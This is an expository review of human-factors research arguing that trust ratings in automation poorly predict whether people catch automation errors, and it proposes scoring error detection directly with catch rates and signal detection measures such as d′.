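# Trust in automation as a proxy for catching its errors, and how to measure error management directly

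## Automation errors, trust and reliance

Automation is technology that takes over part of a person's work. It may gather data, interpret them, recommend a decision or carry one out. Examples include autopilots, alarm systems, diagnostic aids and AI models that write text or code. All of these sometimes make errors, so the people who work with them have to notice the errors, work out what happened and correct them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have examined this task for decades, but many of their studies measure how much people trust the automation, or how often they use it, rather than how well they handle its errors.

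*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) illustrates the difference with a simulated spacecraft. The researchers trained 88 engineering students to supervise the cabin's life support system, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits by itself. When a valve jams or a sensor fails, a master alarm turns red, a clock starts, and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. If the student confirms the diagnosis, the aid carries out the repair. The student can first check tank levels, flow rates and history graphs, but each is hidden until clicked and then appears for only ten seconds. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it. The aid diagnosed five or twenty faults in a row correctly, depending on the group, and then misdiagnosed the next one. Eleven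 students confirmed the wrong diagnosis, although the nitrogen flow, which they could view with one click, was far below its standard level and did not fit that diagnosis.

The wrong diagnosis is an *automation error*, meaning that an automated system gives a wrong output, takes a wrong action or fails to act. It is also a *seeded error*, because the researchers planted it and so knew the right answer. *Reliability* is the share of cases in which the automation is right. For a student who saw twenty right diagnoses and then the wrong one, reliability was 20 out of 21, or about 95%. Half the students had already met one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For the other half, the seeded error was the *first failure*, the first error a person meets after a run of correct automation. First failures get special attention because they have a strong anchoring effect on how people deal with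 the system afterwards, according to *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain responses to the errors of automated agents.

### Detecting, understanding and correcting

In their systematic review, McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2014) use the term *error management* for detecting, understanding and correcting an automation error. Each stage depends on the one before, and a person can succeed at one and fail at the next.

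The eleven students who confirmed the diagnosis failed to detect the error, though not all for the same reason. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of these remembered the nitrogen flow as normal. Someone using only the log of mouse clicks would have concluded that these four had made a complete check.

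A student who does notice the low flow and rejects the diagnosis has detected the aid's error but may not understand what is wrong with the spacecraft. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the simulation more fully. Nine different malfunctions can occur, and two to four readings are enough to identify most of them. The most complex faults look alike on the gauges, so the student has to intervene in the system and watch the response to tell two candidates apart.

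Correction can fail even when the diagnosis is right. The student has to choose the matching repair order from a menu and then control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. A wrong order leaves the alarm red, and poor manual control lets the oxygen drift out of range during the repair.

Two measures follow from these stages. The *catch rate* is the share of automation errors that a person detects, and the *correction rate* is the share that is corrected. The 2010 experiment gives only the catch rate, because the program stopped as soon as a student confirmed or rejected the critical diagnosis. The 77 students who rejected it never had to find the real fault or repair it. *Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) found that pilots in a flight simulator, where the scenario continued, detected disturbances late, seldom diagnosed them and recovered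 inefficiently. The catch rate alone would not have shown the problems with diagnosis and recovery.

McBride and her co-authors sort the factors that affect a person's error management into four groups, which the following examples illustrate.

- **Automation variables** belong to the system. Reliability is one: people tend to monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.
- **Person variables** belong to the user. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, study one of them, a general tendency to monitor automation too little, which they treat as similar to trust but distinct from it.
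- **Task variables** belong to the work, such as the effort that a check costs. When two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, the students of Manzey and colleagues opened about 98% of what they needed. When they also had to intervene in the system, they completed about 91% of the check.
- **Emergent variables** arise only when a particular person works with particular automation on a particular task. Workload is an example.

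Trust belongs in the emergent group because it rises and falls with a person's experience of the system. It is one of many influences on error management, and some of the others, such as the effort a check takes, can change while trust stays the same.

### Trust and calibrated trust

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define *trust* as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They deliberately separate this attitude from behaviour. In the psychological model they borrow, an operator forms beliefs about an aid from what it does, how it works and what its designers built it for. These beliefs shape the operator's trust, trust shapes the intention to use the aid, and the intention leads to actual use if circumstances allow.

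Lee and See write that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may doubt an aid but follow it anyway because other tasks leave no time to check it.

Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level, or overtrust, may lead to what a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley calls *misuse*, which is relying on automation that does not merit it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust below that level, or distrust, may lead to what the same paper calls *disuse*, which is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

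Calibration concerns the general level of trust, while resolution and specificity concern its detail. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust varies with the automation's capability. *Specificity* is how closely that trust is tied to a single function of the system or a single moment. A person with high temporal specificity trusts the automation less exactly when it is less capable.

These distinctions show the limits of calibrated trust. Suppose a student in the spacecraft correctly believes that the aid is right 95% of the time. The student's trust is well calibrated, but it doesn't help the student tell that the twenty-first diagnosis is wrong. Trust would help only if it dropped at that moment. The aid displayed its wrong diagnosis just as it had displayed the right ones, so the student had no reason to trust it less until they looked at the nitrogen flow and registered what it showed.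 In a case like this, the student has to detect the error before their trust can become specific enough to protect against it.

Lee has since moved away from calibration as the goal. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee argue that designers should support an ongoing process of trusting, in which people and automation respond to each other, rather than maximise or calibrate trust. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) objects to the long lists of factors that are supposed to produce trust in AI, and proposes treating trusting as something that emerges. Both proposals are about how to understand trusting, so anyone who adopted either would still need a separate way to find out whether users catch errors.

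### What people do with automation

*Dependence* is the behaviour of using the automation or acting on its output, whether that output is right or wrong. Many authors, including Lee and See, call this reliance, but the word has a narrower meaning in research on alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) separates two responses to a warning system. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* describes *compliance* as the tendency to act when the alarm sounds and *reliance* as the tendency to do nothing while it stays silent. An operator can score high on one and low on the other, for example by responding quickly to every alarm but also checking the gauges between alarms.

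Neither response is good or bad in itself. That depends on whether the alarm is right:

| | There is a fault | There is no fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds, operator acts** (compliance) | Correct response | Commission error |
| **Alarm is silent, operator does nothing** (reliance) | Omission error | Correct response |

An *omission error* is a failure to act because the automation gave no warning. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, whether a false alarm or, as in the spacecraft, a false diagnosis. *Appropriate reliance*, in the broad sense of "reliance", means accepting the automation's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

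Omission and commission errors can change independently within a single system. The spacecraft aid both raises alarms and diagnoses faults. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses checked more carefully for faults without an alarm and made fewer omission errors. They did not check the diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors. With so few participants, this is weak evidence that the experience had no effect on either. Still, it is a good reason to be careful with any single figure for how people treat the aid as a whole.

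Researchers do not always use separate terms for attitude and behaviour. The terms compliance and reliance first appeared in an experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator, and they kept responding to the indicator even when its warnings were not valid. The abstract describes compliance and reliance as two dimensions of users' *trust*, although the experiment measured the students' responses. Readers of a finding about trust therefore have to check whether the researchers questioned people or observed their behaviour.

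*Complacency* means checking automation less than a stated standard requires, so that errors can get through. Merritt and colleagues note that most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than they should, and performance suffers as a result. The third part makes the explanation circular, because if complacency exists only once someone has missed an error, it cannot explain why they missed it. Measuring people's checking against a stated standard avoids this problem. In the spacecraft study, the researchers used a task analysis to establish which readings each diagnosis required, then scored each student on the share of those readings they opened. A student who opens only one of two required readings counts as complacent on this measure, even if the diagnosis they confirm is correct.

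*Automation bias* means letting an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information and weighing of it. Mosier and Skitka, whose 1996 account Reichenbach and colleagues draw on, described a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias overlaps with complacency when the person skips the search, but it also covers cases where the person searches and then gives the result too little weight. One of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading and still confirmed the diagnosis. The student could report afterwards that the readings contradicted the aid, but could not give a clear reason for confirming it. The term is now also applied to AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses it to include the habit of favouring a system's output despite contradictory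 information.

### Why studies measure trust

These terms all describe behaviour, but researchers have usually measured an attitude, trust. Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed experiments from January 2002 to June 2013, observe that much of the research on what guides people's interactions with automation focuses on trust. How people who supervise a system detect errors has received less attention. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, a 2017 review of how the brain registers errors, lists this among the aspects that are "still understudied".

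Money and time explain much of why researchers measure trust instead of measuring error management directly. Reichenbach and her colleagues paid each of their 88 students €70, a little over €6,000 in total. Students trained for about four hours on the first day, had to pass a test on the second, and did the experiment on the third, using software that logged every click. Each student faced one critical wrong diagnosis from the aid, so the experiment gave one yes-or-no result per student on whether they caught it. To measure trust, the researchers used a single question, how trustworthy the aid was, on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". They could ask it before every half-hour block and again at the end.

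Questionnaires alone are cheaper still. Merritt and her co-authors recruited 500 people through an online work platform and paid each of them 50 cents to answer 60 items, about $250 in total. They were testing a new scale of complacency potential, and they also measured behaviour by self-report, asking respondents how often they would monitor the automation in hypothetical scenarios. They say that eye tracking would give stronger evidence.

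Researchers can also reuse a trust question across systems. With one word changed, it fits an autopilot, an alarm or a chatbot, whereas a list of necessary readings fits one simulation. They can also measure trust without knowing which outputs were wrong. Counting caught errors requires that knowledge, which is often missing in ordinary work and whose absence may be why people turned to the automation in the first place. Researchers can send out a trust questionnaire on the day a system is installed, before anyone has found an error in it.

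There was also a theoretical reason to use trust as a proxy for catching errors. Lee and See reported that trust can be measured consistently and that people tend to rely on automation they trust. If trust drives reliance, and too much reliance lets errors through, then a trust score looks like an early, inexpensive way to measure the problem.

That argument depends on every step holding, and early evidence suggests that they may not all hold. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) found that differences in trust between people did not predict who would resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed. Even if trust predicted use, that would not be enough, because using the automation is the correct choice whenever its output is right. To stand in for error management, a trust score would have to distinguish people who will catch the next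 wrong output from people who will let it pass, without favoring those who reject everything. It would also have to help predict whether they can then find the real fault and repair it.

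## Why trust ratings do not show whether errors are caught

Using trust as a proxy assumes that people who trust automation more depend on it more, and that people who depend on it more miss more of its errors. Many experiments have tested the first assumption, but far fewer have tested the second.

### From trust to dependence

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed experiments that measured trust by questionnaire and dependence by what people did, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with its output. The 25 correlations between trust and dependence, drawn from ten papers, averaged .15.

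A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. A correlation of .15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in dependence. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust would also show above-average dependence, compared with 50 if the two measures were unrelated.

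The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, but the extremes come from small samples. The .71 comes from six people in a 1996 paper by Muir and Moray and has a 95% confidence interval of about −.24 to .97. Another group of six in the same paper had a correlation of −.16. The −.23 comes from 18 people in a 1992 study by Lee and Moray. Results from larger samples vary too. Among the 360 people in a 2020 study by Chien and colleagues, trust correlated .30 with compliance when the system automated less of the task and .09 when it automated more.

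The average is a little uncertain. Patton describes the .15 as a weighted mean but gives .13 in the discussion. Weighting the 25 correlations by the sample sizes in Patton's table gives about .165, and a simple average gives about .145. The study by Chien and colleagues carries half of the total weight, and several papers contribute more than one correlation from the same people. Patton also notes that one paper reported its significant correlation with reliance but left out a non-significant one with compliance, which may have raised the average. All of these figures are low, so the choice between them hardly affects the conclusion.

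*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), the published version of the review, also describes the average correlation across people as "quite low". It adds a comparison of experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A developer who makes an aid more reliable and sees trust ratings rise should therefore expect a smaller change in what users do.

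*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested the link with 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator ran four simulated tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to 70% reliability and two at 90%. A six-item questionnaire beforehand measured their general tendency to trust automation, and a 12-item checklist after each trial measured their trust in the system they had just used.

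Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust gave the system higher trust ratings afterwards, but neither measure predicted whether they handed over a task, whether they followed a prompt or how long they left the automation on. The type of task made a much bigger difference. Aviators handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 cases and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a higher workload.

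The sample is too small to show that trust has no effect. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship or one as weak as that in Patton's review. The experiment also measured task scores and use of the automation, not whether people caught its errors. The researchers set reliability by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how closely it kept to its performance targets, but they did not report whether the aviators noticed when it performed badly.

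Some studies find a stronger relationship. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the system got wrong. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Their trust correlated .425 with how often they used the verdict, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation in use.

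One reason may be that the questionnaire asked about people's intention to use the system as well as their beliefs about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which reports the same correlations, treats the scale as a measure of "subjective reliance" rather than trust. Answers about whether someone would use a system's advice should correlate better with actual use than answers about whether the system is trustworthy. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done.

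The choice of questionnaire matters more generally, because existing trust scales do not all measure the same thing, as Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) reports a larger average correlation of .34, which often comes up in this field. That figure describes how strongly various factors relate to trust, not how well trust predicts behaviour.

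Even when trust changes with the automation's performance, the same trust rating can accompany opposite changes in behaviour. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored drones with a collision warning aid. Some aids tended to miss hazards and others to give false alarms, and the researchers made both kinds of error equally noticeable. Both lowered trust by a similar amount. But people complied with more warnings when the aid tended to miss hazards, and relied more on the absence of a warning when it tended to give false alarms. A researcher could not have told from the trust ratings alone which behaviour had declined.

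### From dependence to caught errors

Greater dependence on automation does not always mean worse performance. For the Army aviators, a 10% increase in automation use was associated with a task score about one point higher.

Suppose two people each review 100 outputs from an aid that is right 90% of the time, and each rejects ten. The first person rejects the ten wrong outputs. The second can't tell right from wrong and rejects ten at random, of which one is wrong on average. Both accepted 90 outputs, and both may correctly say that they trust the aid to be right nine times out of ten, but the first person's catch rate is 100% and the second's is 10% on average.

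Better questionnaires would not solve the problem, because a trust rating is a single number about a system, while catching errors means responding differently to its right and wrong outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026) draw the same distinction for AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describing trust as a broad impression and appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong case by case. They found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, after excluding several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer.

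A researcher could ask for a trust rating after every output instead of once at the end. A low rating for a wrong output would then suggest that the person doubted it. But the researcher would have to know which outputs were wrong to interpret the ratings, and could instead record whether the person rejected those outputs. Trust ratings would lose their main practical advantage, which is that researchers can use them without knowing the right answers.

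*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) gives an example in which trust, dependence and accuracy diverged. In the second of two experiments, 163 people decided whether to close a school because of snow. Closing it was correct if at least six inches fell. An automated forecast pointed to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Some forecasts came with raw weather data that could reveal a system miscalculation.

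People gave higher trust ratings at the end for forecasts with raw data, so a researcher with only the ratings would have expected them to depend on those forecasts more. They followed them less often. A researcher with only the dependence figures could have mistaken this for a sign that the data helped people catch errors, but with or without the data, people did no better than the automation alone when it was 70% reliable, and worse when it was 90% reliable. Short thinks the data were ambiguous and that participants did not read them as intended.

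These participants also estimated the less reliable system's error rate fairly accurately, at about 32% on average when the true rate was 30%. But they could not tell from the error rate alone which forecasts were wrong.

### How much trust could predict through dependence

A simple calculation shows how little a trust rating could predict about caught errors if dependence were the only connection. When one measure affects another only through a third, and the relationships are linear, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations along the way. Patton's average for trust and dependence is .15. Suppose that dependence has a correlation of −.5 with catching errors, so that people who depend more on the automation catch clearly fewer of its errors. This second number is an assumption, and a generous one, since dependence is often the right choice. The result is:

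.15 × (−.5) = −.075

Trust would then account for about 0.5% of the variation in how well people catch errors. About 48 of every 100 people with above-average trust would be better than average at catching errors, compared with about 52 of every 100 with below-average trust. That difference is too small to use for choosing reviewers or deciding whether a system is safe to use.

The calculation leaves out several things that could make the true correlation stronger or weaker:

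- **Trust may affect checking directly.** Two pilots might both leave the autopilot on for a whole flight, which makes their dependence equal, while the one who trusts it less looks at the instruments more often.
- **Something else may affect both trust and catching.** An expert may trust a flawed aid less because they know its weak points, and may catch more of its errors for the same reason. Trust would then predict catching without causing it.
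- **Imprecise measures weaken correlations.** If half the variation in the trust ratings and half the variation in the dependence scores were random noise, the underlying correlation would be .30 instead of .15. The chain would then give −.15, which is still only about 2% of the variation. Anyone using the ratings in practice would also still have the noisy version.

The calculation therefore cannot replace measuring trust and error management in the same people, as *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* did.

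### Trust and where people look

Trust seems to be more closely related to monitoring, or how much people look at the automation, than to whether they use it. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and monitoring. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, and trust accounted for about 10% of the variation in monitoring. If monitoring had a correlation of .5 with catching errors, the same calculation as before would give a correlation of −.155 between trust and catching errors, about twice the figure for dependence.

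The evidence for the −.31 correlation is thin, however. It is an unweighted average of three correlations from two samples. Two of them, −.25 and −.27, come from the same 35 people in a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues. The third, −.41, comes from six people in Muir and Moray's paper. Weighting by sample size brings the average to about −.27.

Patton also left out a fourth correlation, which was positive. In a 2012 study by Pak and colleagues, 45 people could open additional information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion, and those who trusted the automation more opened the information more often (.35). Including that result shrinks the average to −.14. Patton excluded it because clicking on information and making sense of it takes much more effort than glancing at a display. That is reasonable, but catching an error often requires this kind of effortful check,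 as it did in the simulated spacecraft.

In the fact-checking experiment, as expected, participants who trusted the AI more reported less often that they had used the evidence documents in their decisions (−.29) and more often that they had used the AI's own explanations (.26). These figures come from what participants said they based each decision on, not from a record of what they opened. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim.

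In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three of their experiments to see which kind of trust goes with looking less often at the task the automation is monitoring. They separated trust based on how well the automation performs, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. Only trust in its performance had a clear relationship, and people who scored higher on it looked at the task less often. An overall trust score that mixes the three could hide this relationship.

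Results like these have encouraged researchers to use eye tracking as a measure of trust. Unlike a questionnaire, it can follow a person moment by moment without interrupting them. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but acknowledges that about 90% of the variation remains unexplained.

Workload makes it risky to treat less looking at an automated task as a sign of more trust. Patton's review includes a 2017 study by Zhang and Yang in which people looked less at the automated task when they had more to do, although their trust did not change. In a 2018 study by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under higher workload also looked less at the automated task, but their trust fell.

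Researchers studying error management also have little reason to convert eye movements into a measure of trust. If they know which reading contradicts a wrong output, an eye tracker can show directly whether and when the person looked at that reading, which is one step in catching the error. It does not show whether the person understood what they saw, so researchers still have to record what the person did next.

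### Reasons for missed errors that trust does not cover

A person can doubt an automated system and still miss its errors, because each stage of error management can fail for reasons unrelated to trust.

Workload is one of the most common reasons trust ratings do not show whether errors are caught. Several studies in Patton's review found that people tend to depend more on automation when both the automated task and their other tasks become more demanding. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted dependence less well when workload was high. If that holds generally, trust ratings are least informative in the busy conditions where errors are easy to miss.

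The effect of workload on trust is less consistent. A 2019 study by Chien and colleagues reported higher trust and more compliance under high workload, while Karpinsky and colleagues found lower trust. Patton could not calculate an overall relationship because too few studies reported the necessary figures. A change in trust therefore does not reliably show whether people are overloaded.

A person may also want to check an output but lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong one. Short's participants had the raw data but could not use them well enough to beat the forecast. In the fact-checking experiment, participants did not know where the evidence documents came from, and some treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A more suspicious person who uses the same rule will make the same mistake.

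People can also look at the right information without taking it in, as four students in the spacecraft experiment did. They had opened every reading the task required, so lowering their trust might not have helped.

Finally, a person may detect an error but lack the time or means to correct it. An operator who spots a wrong repair order with ten seconds left may have to let it run, and a reviewer who rejects an AI system's answer may not know the right one. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 73.4% of the AI's right verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But when they did not use a verdict, they chose to "do more research", which could mean that they thought the AI was wrong or only that they needed more information. Declining a wrong verdict therefore did not always mean that they had identified the error, let alone corrected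 it.

These causes also call for different remedies. An overloaded operator needs fewer tasks or more time, someone who lacks knowledge needs training or clearer information, and someone without the means to intervene needs better controls. A warning to trust the automation less would provide none of these, and it might add to an overloaded operator's workload by prompting more checks.

### What trust ratings can show

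Trust does help explain why people change their behaviour when automation becomes more or less reliable. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, by Chancey, Handley and colleagues, reports an experiment with 88 participants in which trust partly explained, or *mediated*, the effect of false alarms on compliance. More false alarms lowered trust, and lower trust went with less compliance. Patton cites three studies in which trust mediated the effect of reliability on dependence.

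Chancey and Handley propose that trust can influence what a person does with automation only when the person has a clear choice about using it and takes some risk by depending on it. If the person has to use the automation, or loses nothing when it fails, trust has little influence on what they do. This could explain part of the variation between studies.

Mediation is compatible with the low correlations between people, because average trust and average dependence may both fall when an aid becomes less reliable, even if the most trusting people are not the ones who depend on it most. Patton found this pattern consistently in experiments that varied reliability. A fall in average trust after an update may therefore be a useful sign that users have noticed the aid has become worse, but it does not show whether they are catching the additional errors. Researchers also usually measure trust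 in these experiments rather than control it, so something else that changes with reliability, such as people's estimate of the error rate, could explain some of the effect.

Changes in a person's trust over time may also matter more than differences in trust between people. If one operator's trust ratings vary between 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale and another's vary between 7 and 9, both might check the automation less when their trust is near the top of their own range. Comparing the two operators would not reveal this, because people use rating scales differently and have different checking habits. The correlations in Patton's review are all between people, so they cannot rule out a stronger relationship within each person.

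*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) tracked people's moment-to-moment trust over 40 trials with an automated aid. Trust rose more after the automation succeeded if the person had failed at the task themselves. The paper also predicted that trust would fall more after the automation failed if the person could do the task, but found only a weak trend. Trust after the last trial depended on how reliable the automation had been and how inclined the person was to trust it initially.

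Frequent ratings like these can show how people learn from experience, but they do not show whether people catch errors. Trust falls after a person finds out that the automation has failed, either by noticing or by being told. If they miss an error and nobody points it out, they have no reason to lower their rating, and may raise it because the automation seems to have worked again. A steady or rising trust rating can therefore mean either that the automation made no errors or that it made some and the person missed them all.

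Trust ratings are more directly useful for explaining why people reject automation that would help them, though here, too, they work better in combination with other information. In Patton's own experiments, people used optional automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in doing the task themselves. Two people with the same trust rating might make opposite choices if one is much more self-confident. An organisation that wants to know why staff have switched off a good system therefore has reason to ask about both trust and self-confidence.

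Trust also affects what it is like to work with automation. Patton describes an operator who does not trust a system but has to depend on it because the workload is too high to manage alone. The conflict can cause stress, and the operator may watch the automation so closely that their other tasks suffer. A catch rate would not reveal this problem, because the operator might still catch every error.

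## How to score the catching of errors

Researchers who set trust ratings aside often record the *agreement rate*, the share of the automation's output that people accept. It describes behaviour and is easy to log, but it doesn't show whether they accept the right outputs. If an aid is right 80% of the time, a person can accept exactly 80% of its output, the seemingly natural target, and still miss most of the errors.

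### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

Suppose an aid produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two reviewers each accept 80 of them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 78 | 64 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 2 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18 | 4 |
| **Agreement rate** | 80% | 80% |
| **Catch rate** | 90% | 20% |
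| **Final accuracy** | 96% | 68% |

The final accuracy is calculated on the assumption that reviewers end up with a wrong answer whenever they reject a correct output, and fix every wrong output they reject. This is always true for a yes-or-no question, because rejecting the aid's answer means giving the other one.

Reviewer B does no better than someone who rejects every fifth output without reading it. Accepting everything unread would give 80% accuracy, so matching your agreement rate to the aid's reliability is a bad strategy if you can't tell its right outputs from its wrong ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when nobody can detect an aid's errors, people should always follow it if it outperforms them on average and never follow it if it does worse.

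The agreement rate limits the possible catch rate. A reviewer who accepts 95 of these 100 outputs must have accepted at least 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so their catch rate is at most 25%. But a reviewer who accepts exactly 80 could have caught all of the errors or none of them.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. It separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely, and failing to tell when to follow it. Reviewer B scores 32 points less than a perfect reviewer. If the available evidence was good enough to identify every error, all of this loss comes from the second source, because B follows the aid exactly as often as a perfect reviewer would.

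Final accuracy separates A from B, but it can hide other differences. A reviewer who rejects ten wrong outputs and nothing else ends up with 90% accuracy, and so does one who rejects all 20 wrong outputs and ten right ones. If the aid reads medical scans for tumours and its errors are missed tumours, the first reviewer leaves ten patients undiagnosed, while the second causes ten false diagnoses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that people may perform equally well with AI support that recommends an answer and AI support that helps them weigh hypotheses, but make different kinds of mistakes with each.

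Final accuracy also depends heavily on the aid. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which candidates may use an AI model. The *AI floor* is the success rate of a candidate who simply hands in the AI's answer. In the paper's model, if the floor is 80% and a candidate has a 96% chance of success, the question provides about 17% as much information about the candidate as it would with no floor. A researcher who scores reviewers on final accuracy therefore needs many more cases to tell good reviewers from poor ones.

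### Sensitivity and criterion

*Signal detection theory* offers a way to score right and wrong outputs separately and then combine the results. Psychologists have long used it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint tone was present. When a person checks automation, the "signal" is an automation error, and there are four possible outcomes:

- **Hit:** the person rejects a wrong output.
- **Miss:** the person accepts a wrong output.
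- **False alarm:** the person rejects a right output.
- **Correct rejection:** the person accepts a right output. The name is confusing here, but it means that the person correctly rejects the idea that there is an error.

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person rejects. It equals the catch rate if rejecting an output counts as detecting its error. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. These false alarms are the person's, not an alarm system's.

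The theory assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine, so the two sets of suspicions form overlapping bell curves. The person rejects an output when their suspicion exceeds a threshold, the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The usual formulas are:

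d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(.50) is 0 and z(.90) is 1.28. In Excel, the function is NORM.S.INV. The number c describes the criterion. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the curves and positive when the person is reluctant to reject.

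Reviewer A has a hit rate of 18/20, or .90, and a false alarm rate of 2/80, or .025:

d′ = 1.28 − (−1.96) = 3.24

Reviewer B has a hit rate of 4/20 and a false alarm rate of 16/80, both .20:

d′ = −0.84 − (−0.84) = 0

A d′ of zero means that B rejects wrong outputs exactly as often as right ones. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants declined 64.3% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 26.6% of its right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0 if every decision to do more research counts as a rejection.

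d′ has no finite value when someone catches every error or never rejects a right output, because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. A common solution is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/N and a rate of 1 with (N − 0.5)/N, where N is the number of outputs of that kind. The result then depends on the length of the test. A perfect score on five wrong and 20 right outputs gives a d′ of 3.24, the same as reviewer A's, while a perfect score on 20 wrong and 80 right outputs gives 4.46. Researchers should therefore report the counts along with d′ and avoid comparing near-perfect scores from tests of different lengths.

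The d′ formula also assumes that both curves have the same spread. A researcher can relax this assumption by asking people how sure they are that each output is wrong. The ratings show how often a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Statisticians call this the *area under the ROC curve*. It is 50% for someone who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones and 100% for someone who rates every wrong output above every right one. Under the equal-spread assumption, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 76%.

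### Human oversight as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and they distinguish sensitivity from *response bias*, a person's tendency to report an error given the same evidence. They describe how the task, the system and the person can affect each. For example, a display that puts the relevant evidence next to the AI's output might improve sensitivity, while a manager who complains about delays might make reviewers more reluctant to reject outputs.

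Researchers can test such ideas by varying one feature at a time. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. How well they detected errors depended on what they had learned before the task and how the information appeared during it.

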